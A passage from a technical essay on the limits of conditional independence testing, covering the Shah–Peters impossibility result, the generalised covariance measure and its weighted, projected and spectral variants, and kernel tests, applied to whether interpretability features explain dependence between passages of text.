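The theorem shows only that we cannot safely reject independence. To confirm independence, we need an upper bound on I(X;Y|F), and the same idea in reverse shows that no useful upper bound exists without assumptions.

Let F be uniform between 0 and 1, and let r_k(F) be its k-th binary digit, written as +1 or −1. Let X be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of F, and set Y = X · r_k(F). Any two of X, Y and F are independent. But once F is known, X determines Y, because Y equals X when r_k(F) is +1 and −X when it is −1. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|F) is therefore one bit, the maximum for two binary variables.

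Now compare this with full independence, where X and Y are fair signs unrelated to each other and to F. Relative to that distribution, a triple (x,y,f) has density 1 + xy·r_k(f), which is 2 if the triple obeys the rule and 0 if it does not. Let φ be the probability that some fixed procedure declares independence after observing n triples. Writing E₀ for averages under full independence and E_k for averages under the rule with digit k, we have

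E_k[φ] = E₀[ φ · (1 + x₁y₁r_k(f₁)) · … · (1 + x_n y_n r_k(f_n)) ]

Multiplying out the brackets gives 2ⁿ terms. One is E₀[φ], and each of the others contains at least one factor r_k(f), which alternates between +1 and −1 on strips of width 2⁻ᵏ. The procedure does not change with k, so as the strips get narrower, its behaviour on neighbouring strips becomes nearly the same on average, and the positive and negative contributions cancel. Therefore E_k[φ] tends to E₀[φ]. For large k, the procedure declares independence almost as often when X and Y have one bit of conditional dependence as when they have none.

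If an upper bound U is valid with probability 95% for every distribution, it must be at least one bit in 95% of samples for every k. By the same limit, this also holds under full independence. Two signs can never share more than one bit, so in those samples U adds nothing to what we knew before collecting any data. An equivalence test has the same problem. For any threshold up to one bit, its probability of confirming true independence is no greater than its permitted rate of false confirmations.

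The two constructions differ only in what the late digit of F records:

| Digit k of F records | I(X;Y) given the first k−1 digits | I(X;Y) given all of F |
|---|---|---|
| X, where Y is a copy of X | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| XY, where X and Y are independent | 0 bits | 1 bit |

We can't determine which value belongs in the last column from a sample that resolves F only to k−1 digits. The second row is also a finely striped version of the feature that fires when two paragraphs agree, and that feature made independent observations dependent.

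### Weaker guarantees

We might avoid this problem by requiring only pointwise level, under which the t-test still eventually detects every nonzero mean. For some years it was unclear whether a test of conditional independence could likewise eventually detect every dependence. Györfi and Walk published such a test in 2012, but Neykov and colleagues found a gap in the proof. The proof assumed that variables independent given F remain independent when we average over a range of F values, which is generally false.

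Sutherland settled the question in September 2026. For any test with pointwise level α and any margin, however small, there is a dependent distribution against which the test's limiting power exceeds α by no more than that margin. So no test with pointwise level is consistent against all alternatives. The proof supposes that a test eventually rejects every dependent distribution with probability at least ρ, and builds a single independent distribution that defeats it:

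1. Divide the range of F into infinitely many intervals. Begin with a distribution under which X and Y are independent given F, and make them dependent in one interval that holds a small share of the texts. The whole distribution is now dependent, so at some sample size n₁ the test rejects with probability close to ρ.
2. Replace the dependent part with an independent imitation whose digits are so late that, at sample size n₁, the test rejects almost as often as before.
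3. Make X and Y dependent in another interval, with so few texts that a sample of n₁ will very probably contain none of them. Find a larger sample size n₂ at which the test rejects, insert another imitation, and continue.

In the resulting distribution, X and Y are independent given F in every interval, and so overall. But at each of the infinitely many sample sizes n₁, n₂, …, the test rejects conditional independence with probability close to ρ. A test with pointwise level α must therefore have ρ ≤ α.

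This is a weaker limit than Shah and Peters', since it leaves the test free to detect many alternatives. Sutherland constructs a measure of dependence Δ, between 0 and 1, that is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given F, together with an estimate that converges to Δ for every distribution. For two-valued observations we can take

Δ = E | P(X=1, Y=1 | F) − P(X=1 | F) · P(Y=1 | F) |

and estimate the three probabilities by averaging over bins of F that shrink as the sample grows. After choosing a threshold δ, the test rejects with probability α + (1−α)·min(1, Δ̂/δ), where Δ̂ is the estimate. As n grows, its rejection probability tends to

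α + (1−α) · min(1, Δ/δ)

The limiting probability of rejection equals α under independence, exceeds α under any dependence, and reaches 1 once Δ is at least δ. With α = 5% and δ = 0.1, a distribution with Δ = 0.02 gives a limiting power of 24%. Lowering δ as the sample grows would make the test consistent against every alternative, but the test would then reject some independent distribution with probability approaching 1 along a sequence of sample sizes.

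Because Δ̂ converges to Δ, it allows a kind of verification. If we declare the dependence small whenever Δ̂ is below ε/2, then as we collect more texts we will eventually be right for every distribution with Δ = 0 and every distribution with Δ ≥ ε. But how many texts we need depends on the distribution. In the example where XY = r_k(F), Δ is 1/4 for every k. When k = 30, there are about a billion strips, and Δ̂ stays close to zero until the bins are narrower than the strips and contain several texts each. No sample size is large enough for every k, so a declaration based on 10,000 texts, or any other fixed number, is not guaranteed to be right.

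### Finite precision and gradual change

Another possible way around the problem relies on the fact that instruments record only finitely many digits. Boeken and colleagues consider tests that use measurements with some margin of error. A researcher can ask for a smaller margin as often as necessary, and the test can suspend judgement, but any verdict it gives must be the same for every value inside the margin. This requirement might seem to exclude the troublesome distributions, since nobody could read their late digits.

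If F can vary continuously, no test of whether X and Y are independent given F is consistent for all distributions. We can approximate any distribution by a finite number of points and then nudge the points until each has its own value of F, which makes X and Y independent given F. We can also approximate any distribution arbitrarily closely by distributions in which X and Y are dependent given F. So neither hypothesis is closed, and finite-precision measurements cannot distinguish them. Boeken and colleagues left open whether requiring a density would make a consistent test possible, and Sutherland's theorem implies that it would not.

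One of their examples doesn't need strange digits. Suppose all the variables are Gaussian, and a common cause G gives X and Y a correlation of 1/2 but leaves them independent given G. Let F be G multiplied by a scale factor. If the factor is nonzero, however small, X and Y are also independent given F, because dividing F by the factor recovers G. If the factor is zero, F is constant and explains none of the correlation. An instrument with a fixed margin of error cannot distinguish a very small factor from zero.

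What goes wrong here is that a tiny change in F comes with a large change in X. Boeken and colleagues exclude this with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the distribution of X can change:

d( P(X | F=f), P(X | F=f′) ) ≤ L · |f − f′|

Here d is a distance between distributions, and L is a constant we must choose in advance. Under this condition, the independent distributions form a closed set, and a consistent test exists that also controls its type I error uniformly. Only one of X and Y needs to satisfy the condition, and more general limits on the rate of change also work. If we assume only that some finite L exists, without knowing its value, a consistent test still exists, but uniform control is no longer guaranteed.

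For verification, however, this condition is too weak. When XY = r_k(F), X on its own is a fair coin flip at every value of F, and so is Y. The condition therefore holds with L = 0, yet X and Y share one bit given F. To exclude this case, we have to limit how fast the joint distribution of X and Y changes, as Neykov and colleagues do for the dependent distributions they want to detect:

Σ | p(x,y|f) − p(x,y|f′) | ≤ L · |f − f′|

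The sum runs over all values of x and y. Neighbouring strips can then differ only slightly, so very fine stripes can hide only very weak dependence, and with enough data we can bound the dependence that remains. The amount of data needed depends on L and the number of features.

Boeken and colleagues note that their Lipschitz condition can itself be tested, and they call the combined procedure assumption-free because its null hypothesis includes the condition as well as the independence of X and Y given F. The alternative is that at least one of these is false. The test therefore has a valid level without further assumptions, but it may reject only because X changes quickly with F. A sample can refute gradual change but not confirm it, because gradual change is part of the null hypothesis. Someone who wants to verify independence still has to get L from outside the sample.

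### Activations as 16-bit numbers

The theorem concerns continuous features, but computers often store activations in 16 bits. One could object that every feature is then discrete, so the permutation test within groups should work.

This objection has some force for a single feature. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, so even if 10,000 texts were spread evenly over them, we would expect about 760 pairs with the same value. But ten such numbers have 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, possible combinations. If a billion texts were spread evenly over these, the chance of any repeat would be about 3 in 10³¹. Real activations are far from evenly spread, but even if each number effectively took only 100 values, independently of the others, 10,000 texts would almost certainly contain no repeat. Recording only which features are active doesn't solve the problem either, because an autoencoder with 82,944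 features, 64 of them active at a time, allows more than 10²²⁵ different sets of active features.

When repeats are this rare, the impossibility result survives almost unchanged. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a version of this case as an exercise, and a short argument gives the bound. Take a dependent distribution Q with discrete F. For each possible value of F, draw one pair (X,Y) in advance from its distribution given that value, and write it in a table. Then generate texts by drawing F as before and reading X and Y from the table. Under any one table, F determines both observations, so they are independent given F and the test may reject with probability at most α. As long as no value of F repeats, however, the sample uses each entry at most once, and averaged over all tables it has the same distribution as a sample from Q. Hence

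power ≤ α + P(some value of F repeats)

Tables that record only the sign of XY give the same limit for certification. If a procedure wrongly certifies independence at most 5% of the time, its chance of correctly certifying independence is at most 5% plus the probability that a value of F repeats in the sample. The limit therefore depends on how likely values of F are to repeat, regardless of whether F is discrete.

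### Are the counterexamples too unnatural to matter?

The most natural objection is that no real network records the word "court" in the thirtieth decimal of a feature. Neykov and colleagues describe the conditional distributions behind the theorem as "wildly discontinuous", and show that testing becomes possible when we exclude them. If we are confident that such distributions don't occur in nature, we need not worry about the theorem.

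This reply is reasonable, but it assumes smoothness, and that assumption has to be stated explicitly, with a number. Excluding discontinuities is not enough, because continuous changes can still be as steep as we like. Sutherland proves that the limit on pointwise tests remains even if they need to keep their level only for independent distributions with continuous densities, under which X and Y change continuously with F, and even if the alternatives have infinitely smooth densities. A guarantee requires a specific bound, such as L, in specific units, and the example of the rescaled common cause shows that an ordinary feature can violate any given bound if its scale is small enough.

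With many features, we can construct counterexamples without using late digits. Suppose F consists of thirty features, and we record only whether each is above or below its median. If the features are independent, all 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, are equally likely. The chance that at least two of 10,000 texts share a combination is less than 5%, so by the bound above, a test with level 5% for all independent distributions on these combinations has power below 10% against every alternative. The dependence it misses may be as strong as possible and may vary only with thirty yes-or-no facts about the text. A typical table of this kind is still an odd thing for a network to compute, and we might rule it out by assuming that X and Y depend on the features in some simple way. But that assumption is much stronger than assuming that the thirtieth decimal carries no information.

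We also have reason to expect real features to contain information in their late digits, because F is a function of the whole text T. If we compute a feature at the end of a text, changing any earlier word, such as "court" in the first paragraph, will usually change the feature's strength slightly. In exact arithmetic, two different texts would presumably almost never have the same strength, so F would determine T and make any two passages trivially independent given F. The distribution P, in which the late digits reveal X, may therefore describe exact activations better than Q does. When researchers say that a feature explains a dependence, they must mean the feature at some limited resolution.

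We can make that resolution explicit by adding noise. Scale a feature to lie between 0 and 1, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and condition on the noisy value V instead of F. For any event A concerning X and Y, differentiating P(A|V=v) gives

slope of P(A|V=v) = Cov(1_A, F | V=v) / σ²

where 1_A equals 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. Both 1_A and F lie between 0 and 1, so their covariance is at most 1/4, and the slope is at most 1/(4σ²) in either direction. With σ = 0.1, the slope is at most 25, so moving V by 0.001 changes the probability of any event by at most 0.025. This limit holds for every distribution of texts, because it comes from noise that we added ourselves.

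Conditioning on V instead of F changes the hypothesis we test. If X and Y are independent given the exact F, they will usually be slightly dependent given V, just as they were when we recorded only whether a feature fires. A large σ can make a good feature look bad, but a small σ allows steep changes again and requires more texts to bound the dependence.

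## Tests based on regression residuals

For a real feature, it is hard to justify a numerical limit on how fast the distribution of X and Y changes with F. Shah and Peters instead assume that we can predict X and Y separately from F with small enough errors, which researchers are more used to judging. Their test checks whether the errors in predicting X are correlated with the errors in predicting Y.

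### The generalised covariance measure

Suppose for now that X and Y are single numbers. Write f(F) and g(F) for their means given F, so that

X = f(F) + ε and Y = g(F) + ξ

The residuals ε and ξ have mean zero at every value of F. If X and Y are independent given F, the product εξ also has mean zero at every value of F. The generalised covariance measure (GCM) tests whether the overall mean of this product is zero:

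1. Regress X on F, by any method from linear regression to a neural network, to get an estimate f̂ of f. Regress Y on F to get an estimate ĝ of g.
2. For each text i, multiply the two residuals: Rᵢ = (xᵢ − f̂(Fᵢ)) · (yᵢ − ĝ(Fᵢ)).
3. Compute T = √n · mean(R) / sd(R), where sd is the standard deviation.
4. Compare T with a standard normal distribution. At the 5% level, reject conditional independence if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

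In the "court" and "judge" corpus of 1,000 texts, a correct regression predicts an 80% chance of each word in legal texts and 20% in the others. The products of the residuals sum to exactly zero, so T = 0. A regression that ignored F would predict 50% everywhere, which gives T = 12.2, and the test would strongly but wrongly reject conditional independence given F.

### How accurate the regressions must be

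Let aᵢ = f(Fᵢ) − f̂(Fᵢ) and cᵢ = g(Fᵢ) − ĝ(Fᵢ) be the errors of the two regressions on text i. Multiplying out the residuals gives

√n · mean(R) = (1/√n) · [ Σ εᵢξᵢ + Σ εᵢcᵢ + Σ ξᵢaᵢ + Σ aᵢcᵢ ]

Under the null hypothesis, the first sum consists of independent terms with mean zero, so it is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. Each term in the two middle sums is the noise in one observation times the regression error for the other. Since ε has mean zero even given all the values of Y and F, the terms of Σ εᵢcᵢ tend to cancel, and the sum becomes negligible as the errors cᵢ shrink. The same applies to Σ ξᵢaᵢ.

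The terms of the last sum need not cancel, because both regressions may err in the same direction on the same texts. If A_f and A_g are the mean squared errors, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

| (1/√n) · Σ aᵢcᵢ | ≤ √( n · A_f · A_g )

T is therefore approximately standard normal if A_f · A_g shrinks faster than 1/n. This holds if each mean squared error shrinks faster than 1/√n, though one regression can converge more slowly if the other converges faster. If these conditions hold uniformly over a class of null distributions, along with mild conditions on the spread of εξ, the GCM has uniform level over that class.

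The requirement can still be strict for a finite sample. Suppose both regressions in the "court" corpus predict 70% and 30% instead of 80% and 20%. Each mean squared error is only 0.01, but T rises from 0 to 1.9, just short of rejection. In a corpus ten times larger with the same proportions, T would be 5.9. To keep this bias below a tenth of a standard deviation with 10,000 texts, both predictions would have to be within about 1.3 percentage points of the correct values. A larger sample makes the test more sensitive to regression error as well as to dependence, so the regressions have to become more accurate as the sample grows.

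The GCM doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because it keeps its level only where the regressions work. When the thirtieth decimal of F encodes X, the true f(F) equals X, but no practical regression will recover this function, so the GCM wrongly rejects independence. Shah and Peters demonstrated the same problem with smooth functions. They set X and Y each equal to exp(−F²/2) · sin(aF) plus independent noise, so that X and Y are independent given F for every a. For samples of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, they could always find an a that made the function oscillate fast enough for the GCM with boosted regression trees to reject independence more than 5% of the time.

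With more features, the regressions become harder. For d features, the product condition requires at least one of f and g to have roughly d/2 derivatives, so twenty features require about ten. Without this smoothness, the Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero, can still be accurate enough if X and Y each depend linearly on only a few of many features. This might suit sparse autoencoder features, but it requires assuming that each passage of text depends linearly on only a few of them.

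### Why the test uses correlation

If X and Y are independent given F, it may seem natural to test whether the residuals are independent, which is a stronger property than being uncorrelated. But this can go wrong even with perfect regressions. In an example from Shah and Peters, F, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal variables, and

X = F · N₁ and Y = F · N₂

Given F, X and Y are independent. Both conditional means are zero, so the residuals are X and Y. They are uncorrelated but not independent, because a large |F| tends to make both large in magnitude. Their squares have a correlation of 0.25. A good test will therefore reject independence of the residuals, although F explains all the dependence between X and Y. A feature for emotional writing could behave like this if it made the sentiment of both paragraphs more extreme without indicating whether that sentiment was positive or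 negative.

The usual test for partial correlation fails here too, even though the regressions are trivially linear. It divides by the product of the two residuals' standard deviations, which is 1, but the standard deviation of the product XY is √3, so a nominal 5% test would reject about 26% of the time. The GCM divides by the standard deviation of the products, so it keeps its level. Testing the residuals for independence is valid under the further assumption that the noise in X and Y doesn't depend on F.

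### Dependence that averages to zero

The GCM can only detect dependence that makes the average of Cov(X,Y|F) differ from zero. For example, suppose F is equally likely to be positive or negative and, given F, X and Y are standard normal with correlation +1/2 when F is positive and −1/2 when it is negative. The average covariance is zero, so the GCM rejects conditional independence about 5% of the time however many texts we have, even though I(X;Y|F) is 0.21 bits. The feature that fires when two paragraphs agree is a more extreme case. The product of the residuals is +0.25 when it fires and −0.25 otherwise, which averages to zero, although X determines Y once F is known.

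*The Weighted Generalised Covariance Measure* (Scheidegger, Hörrmann and Bühlmann, 2021) multiplies each product Rᵢ by a weight w(Fᵢ) before computing T. Under the null hypothesis, εξ has mean zero at every value of F, so any bounded weight leaves the overall mean at zero. In the example with correlations of ±1/2, a weight of +1 for positive F and −1 for negative F raises the average from 0 to 1/2. With only 100 texts, T would then be about 4.5.

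In practice we don't know where the covariance changes sign. One version of the test estimates this by regressing the products of residuals on F in part of the sample. It uses the sign of the prediction as the weight and computes T from the remaining texts. The split is necessary because if we chose the weights on the same texts, we could make every weighted product positive, and T would always be large. Another version uses a fixed set of weights that switch from −1 to +1 at various thresholds of each feature, plus a constant weight, and takes the largest |T|. Each of these weights depends on at most one feature, so this version can miss a covariance whose sign depends on a combination of features, such as whether two features are both high or both low.

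Such changes of sign can occur in simple models. In one of the simulations by Scheidegger and colleagues, X is F plus a little noise, and Y depends on F and on X². Raising X increases X² when F is positive and lowers it when F is negative, so the covariance changes sign at F = 0. With 200 observations, the GCM had almost no power, while both weighted tests had considerable power. When Y depended linearly on X instead, the GCM did best.

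Their results on real data were also mixed. They tested which variables help predict an outcome given all the others, and found this many significant variables:

| Outcome | Variables tested | GCM | Estimated weight | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices in Boston | 13 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Shares of online news articles | 58 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Power from a simulated wave farm | 32 | 0 | 11 | 32 |

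We have a good idea of the right answer only for the wave farm. Its variables are the coordinates of 16 interchangeable machines, so by symmetry either all of them should matter or none should. The GCM and the fixed weights each gave an answer consistent with this symmetry, but the GCM's answer, that none matter, is almost certainly wrong because the machines' positions presumably affect the power.

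If X and Y each take two values, the average product under the ideal weight is Δ, the measure of dependence in Sutherland's pointwise test. Δ is zero only when X and Y are independent given F, so the weighted GCM with an estimated weight can detect any dependence between them given F, provided that the regressions are accurate and the sign of the covariance can be learned from the sample. The sign can't be learned when XY equals a late binary digit of F, because it alternates too quickly as F changes.

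### The projected covariance measure

For other observations, the covariance may be zero at every value of F even though X and Y are dependent. Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*, give the example Y = X² + noise, where X, F and the noise are independent standard normal variables. X is useful for predicting Y, but the covariance of X and X² is zero, so no weight lets the test detect this dependence.

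Their test concerns conditional mean independence, which means that E[Y|X,F] = E[Y|F]. In other words, once we know F, learning X doesn't improve the best prediction of Y, as measured by squared error. This holds exactly when the residual of Y is uncorrelated with every function of X and F that has finite variance. The projected covariance measure (PCM) searches for a function that would reveal a correlation:

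1. On half of the texts, regress Y on X and F together. Regress the resulting predictions on F alone and subtract, which leaves an estimate of what X adds to the prediction of Y.
2. Divide this estimate by an estimate of the variance of Y given X and F, so that noisier texts count for less. Call the result h(X,F).
3. On the other half, regress Y on F and h(X,F) on F, multiply the residuals and compute T as in the GCM.
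4. At the 5% level, reject if T is above 1.645. The test is one-sided because the first half of the sample has already been used to choose a function with a positive covariance.

In the example, h(X,F) is close to a multiple of X² − 1, which is strongly correlated with Y. The result depends on the random split, so Lundborg and colleagues recommend averaging T over several splits, and they use six in their simulations. X can be anything the regression method accepts, including a whole paragraph, but Y has to be a number.

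Their simulations with random forests used seven features and 10,000 to 40,000 observations, because the conditional means were complicated. In the null settings, the averaged PCM rejected less than 5% of the time, while the GCM and its weighted versions rejected too often, though less so in larger samples. Only the PCM had good power in all three alternative settings, each of which added a term in X² to Y.

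Conditional mean independence is weaker than conditional independence unless Y takes only two values. Suppose X = S · N₁ and Y = S · N₂, as in the earlier example, except that the common scale S is a hidden quantity unrelated to F. X and Y are now dependent given F, because |Y| tends to be large when |X| is large. But the mean of each variable doesn't depend on the value of the other, so the PCM misses the dependence whichever variable is the response.

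### Observations with many dimensions

Applying the GCM to the squares X² and Y² would detect the hidden scale. If the scale were F itself, the regressions would predict both squares from F, and the test would correctly find nothing. More generally, we can choose several functions of X and several of Y in advance and test every pair. The same procedure works when X and Y already have many dimensions, as when we represent passages by text embeddings.

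Shah and Peters compute T for every pair of a coordinate of X and a coordinate of Y, and use the largest |T| as the test statistic. To find the critical value, they estimate the correlations between the products of residuals, simulate many normal vectors with those correlations, and take the 95th percentile of the largest absolute entry. With 100 coordinates on each side, there are 10,000 pairs but only 200 regressions. If the pairs were unrelated, the critical value would be about 4.6, compared with 1.96 for a single pair. Their theory covers cases with more pairs than texts, under slightly stricter conditions on the regressions. A sum of squares over all pairs would be less robust because it would add up the biases from regression error, whereas the bias of the maximum is no larger than the largest bias of any single pair.

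*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies the GCM to the units of a neural representation. It regresses a response and the scores of a group of units on those of the remaining units, then tests whether the residuals are correlated. A rejection is evidence that the group carries information about the response that the other units lack. The test is better suited to this than to verifying a mediator, because here the researcher hopes to reject the null hypothesis.

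The functions chosen in advance determine which dependences the test can find. *GFCM* (2026) offers sets of functions for different purposes, including some for dependence in the tails of a distribution, and characterises which alternatives each set detects or misses.

### The spectral GCM and later comparisons

Miyazaki and Uematsu (2025), in *Testing Conditional Independence via the Spectral Generalized Covariance Measure*, choose the functions from the data. They start with a kernel, which is a function that scores the similarity of two values. On a fifth of the sample, they compute the principal components that the kernel gives for X and for Y, and keep enough of them to account for most of the variance. On the rest of the sample, they regress each component on F. For each text i and each pair of components p and q, this gives a product of residuals Rᵢ(p,q). They then compare texts with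 one another:

statistic = (1/n) · Σ k(Fᵢ,Fⱼ) · Rᵢ(p,q) · Rⱼ(p,q)

The sum runs over all pairs of texts and all pairs of components, n is the number of texts in this part of the sample, and k(Fᵢ,Fⱼ) is the similarity of their features. When the correlation is +1/2 for positive F and −1/2 for negative F, two texts on the same side of zero tend to have products of residuals with the same sign, so multiplying these two products tends to give a positive number. Since k gives more weight to pairs of texts with similar F, the dependence no longer averages to zero. To find the critical value, Miyazaki and Uematsu multiply the products of residuals by random numbers with mean zero and recompute the statistic 2,000 times. The regressions must again satisfy a product-of-errors condition, now with the errors summed over all the components.

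The simulations that Shah and Peters published with the GCM used 50 to 400 observations and boosted trees. The GCM kept its level once the sample was large enough to estimate the conditional means, and it detected dependence well. But every alternative added a multiple of X to Y, which is the kind of dependence the GCM is best at finding. Miyazaki and Uematsu started from one of the same null distributions and added two harder alternatives, in which a hidden variable U affects Y linearly and X through U². With 400 observations, the tests rejected independence at the 5% level in these percentages of 1,000 simulated samples:

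| Relation between X and Y given F | GCM | Weighted GCM | Spectral GCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.5 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Linear dependence | 97.6 | 85.0 | 82.0 |
| Covariance changes sign with F | 6.4 | 55.3 | 97.4 |
| Covariance zero at every F | 7.2 | 8.6 | 67.5 |

In the last two rows, the GCM rejects about as often as it does under independence, as the theory predicts. The spectral GCM is the only one of the three with substantial power in every row, but it has lower power against linear dependence, especially in small samples. With 100 observations, it detected the linear dependence 21% of the time, compared with 57% for the GCM. When the conditional means oscillated twice as fast, the false rejection rate at that sample size was 14% for the GCM and 21% for the weighted GCM, but 6% for the spectral GCM.

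These simulations had a single feature. In another set with 10 to 50 features and 200 to 600 observations, the spectral GCM was still the most powerful of the tests that controlled their false positive rate, but its power fell steadily as the number of features grew. The spectral GCM's main idea comes from kernel tests, and *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) shows that the ordinary GCM corresponds to a kernel test with very simple kernels.

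### What a non-rejection means for features

If the GCM doesn't reject for two passages and a set of features, and the regressions are accurate enough, a researcher can report a confidence interval for the average covariance, mean(R) ± 1.96 · sd(R)/√n. With 10,000 texts like those in the "court" corpus, the interval would have a half-width of about 0.003, which corresponds to a residual correlation of 0.02. The interval gives an upper bound on the average covariance but not on I(X;Y|F), which can be as high as one bit for two-valued observations even when their average covariance is zero.

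Weighting the products doesn't provide the missing upper bound on Δ. For two-valued observations, any weight between −1 and 1 gives an average product of at most Δ, and only the ideal weight reaches it. A large weighted average therefore shows that Δ is large, but a small one may only mean we chose the wrong weight. The PCM has the same limitation, since a poor estimate of what X adds to the prediction of Y will also produce a small T.

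The interval also depends on regressions whose accuracy we can't fully check. Errors in opposite directions can hide a real dependence. If one regression in the "court" corpus predicted 70% and 30% while the other predicted 90% and 10%, their errors would cancel a true residual covariance of 0.01. Prediction error on new texts doesn't show how accurate a regression is, because it includes noise that no regression could remove. The regression that predicts 70% and 30% has a mean squared prediction error of 0.17, and the correct one has 0.16, but someone who sees only the 0.17 can't tell how much of it is noise. Finding a better regression can show that the current one is inadequate, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the current one is good enough. A non-rejection by the GCM therefore means that the test detected no average correlation between the residuals, assuming both regressions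 were accurate.

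## Kernel tests

The GCM compares one function of X with one function of Y, and its extensions add functions that someone has to choose or learn from the data. Kernel tests check infinitely many functions of X, Y and F at once. They rely on a theorem that Daudin proved in 1980. In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, He, Pogodin and colleagues put it in a convenient form: X and Y are independent given F if and only if

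E[ w(F) · (u(X) − E[u(X)|F]) · (v(Y) − E[v(Y)|F]) ] = 0

for all functions u, v and w with finite variance. The GCM checks only u(X) = X, v(Y) = Y and w(F) = 1, and the weighted GCM also varies w.

### How a kernel covers many functions

The most common kernel is the Gaussian one, which scores the similarity of two numbers as

k(x,x′) = exp( −(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²) )

The width ℓ determines how close two values must be to count as similar. We can also write this score as the inner product of two infinite lists, φ(x) and φ(x′), where the entries of φ(x) are

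exp(−x²/(2ℓ²)) · (x/ℓ)ʲ / √(j!) for j = 0, 1, 2, …

The list φ(x) is the embedding of x. Weighted sums of its entries can approximate any function of x with finite variance as closely as we like, which makes the kernel "universal". So if no entry of φ(X) is correlated with any entry of φ(Y) once we account for F, then no finite-variance function of X is correlated with any such function of Y once we account for F. The tests use only the inner products of these infinite lists, which the kernel gives directly, so we don't have to compute the lists themselves. X and Y can therefore be anything whose similarity we can score, including passages of text.

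### The KCI statistic

Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, introduced the kernel conditional independence (KCI) test. Researchers now usually compute it like this:

1. Choose a kernel for each of X, Y and F.
2. Estimate the conditional mean embedding μ_X(f) = E[φ(X)|F=f], which lists the conditional means of all the entries of φ(X). Kernel ridge regression estimates it as a weighted sum of the embeddings of m training texts, with weights (K + mλI)⁻¹k(f). Here K contains the similarities between the training texts' features, k(f) contains the similarity of f to each of them, and λ penalises complicated fits. Estimate μ_Y in the same way.
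3. Compute the centred kernel matrices. For texts i and j, A_ij is the inner product of the residuals φ(xᵢ) − μ̂_X(Fᵢ) and φ(xⱼ) − μ̂_X(Fⱼ), and B_ij is the same for Y.
4. Multiply each pair of entries by the similarity of the two texts' features, and average over all pairs of different texts:

KCI_n = 1/(n(n−1)) · Σ k(Fᵢ,Fⱼ) · A_ij · B_ij

The spectral GCM of Miyazaki and Uematsu uses nearly the same sum but keeps only the leading components of each embedding.

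With exact embeddings, KCI_n estimates

KCI = E[ k(F,F′) · ⟨C(F), C(F′)⟩ ]

where F and F′ come from two independent texts, and C(f) is the table of covariances between the entries of φ(X) and φ(Y) among texts with F = f. If all three kernels are universal, KCI is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given F.

For example, suppose F is equally likely to be positive or negative, and X and Y have a correlation of +1/2 when F is positive and −1/2 when it is negative. For simplicity, let φ(X) = X and φ(Y) = Y. If k(F,F′) is 1 when the two texts' features have the same sign and 0 otherwise, half of the pairs contribute 1/4 each, so KCI = 1/8. If k is always 1, the other half contribute −1/4 each, so KCI = 0.

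According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), the running time of a kernel test typically grows with the cube of the sample size, so ten times as many texts take a thousand times as long. Two faster approximations, RCIT and RCoT, replace the infinite embeddings with a limited number of random waves.

### The rejection threshold

If the embeddings are exact and the null hypothesis is true, n·KCI_n approaches a weighted sum of squared normal variables, each minus its mean. This is a chi-squared mixture, and its weights depend on the unknown distribution of the data. Researchers have three ways to approximate it:

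- Estimate the weights from the eigenvalues of the kernel matrices and simulate the mixture.
- Use a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance, which is faster.
- Use the wild bootstrap, which gives each text a random sign sᵢ, multiplies each term of the sum by sᵢsⱼ, and repeats this many times to find the 95th percentile.

In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the gamma approximation produced slightly too many false rejections. Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues also got incorrect p-values from it in *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) and switched to the wild bootstrap.

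All three methods give a threshold proportional to 1/n, and none of them allows for errors in the estimated embeddings. For example, the random signs make the bootstrap statistics average zero even when regression errors have pushed the real statistic above zero.

The KCI paper, first published in 2011, contains a proof sketch meant to cover both true and estimated embeddings. He et al. noticed that the argument uses a property that ridge regression with a fixed penalty may not have, and the original authors agreed there is a gap. The result does hold for the true embeddings. In the original simulations, with one to five features and 200 or 400 observations, the test rejected true null hypotheses at close to the nominal rate, so the gap need not matter when the regressions are easy.

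### The GCM as a simple kernel test

Let φ(X) = X, φ(Y) = Y and k(F,F′) = w(F)·w(F′). KCI is then the square of

E[ w(F) · (X − E[X|F]) · (Y − E[Y|F]) ]

which is the quantity the weighted GCM estimates. Setting w = 1 gives the ordinary GCM. The GCM is only nearly a special case of KCI, because it keeps the sign of the average and divides it by its standard error.

When X and Y have many dimensions, KCI sums the squares of all the averages instead of taking the largest, which makes it less robust to regression errors. With a Gaussian kernel, KCI implicitly runs infinitely many regressions, although those for later entries get less and less weight.

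### With the true embeddings

Suppose someone told us μ_X and μ_Y exactly. He and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian kernels, we could then reject whenever

KCI_n > 32 · √( ln(1/α) / (n−1) )

This test has level α at every sample size, and its power tends to one against every alternative. However, it is very conservative. KCI is never above 1 for Gaussian kernels, but the threshold at the 5% level is above 1 until there are about 3,000 texts, and it is still 0.55 with 10,000.

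Still, with the true embeddings, the test achieves what Shah and Peters proved impossible without assumptions, because those embeddings determine the distributions of X given F and of Y given F. For example, if the thirtieth decimal of F records X, then μ_X changes with that decimal, and the residuals of X are zero. He et al. conclude that the difficulty comes entirely from estimating the embeddings.

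This conclusion is right about false rejections, but KCI can also be small when X and Y are strongly dependent given F. In the earlier example where the k-th binary digit of F determines whether the signs X and Y agree, each sign alone is independent of F, so the embeddings are constant and easy to estimate. But with F uniform between 0 and 1 and a Gaussian kernel of width 0.1 on F, KCI is at most about 2^(−2k−1). For the tenth digit, this is less than one millionth, although X and Y share one bit given F. So even with exact embeddings, a small KCI puts an upper bound on I(X;Y|F) only if we also limit how fast the joint distribution of X and Y changes with F.

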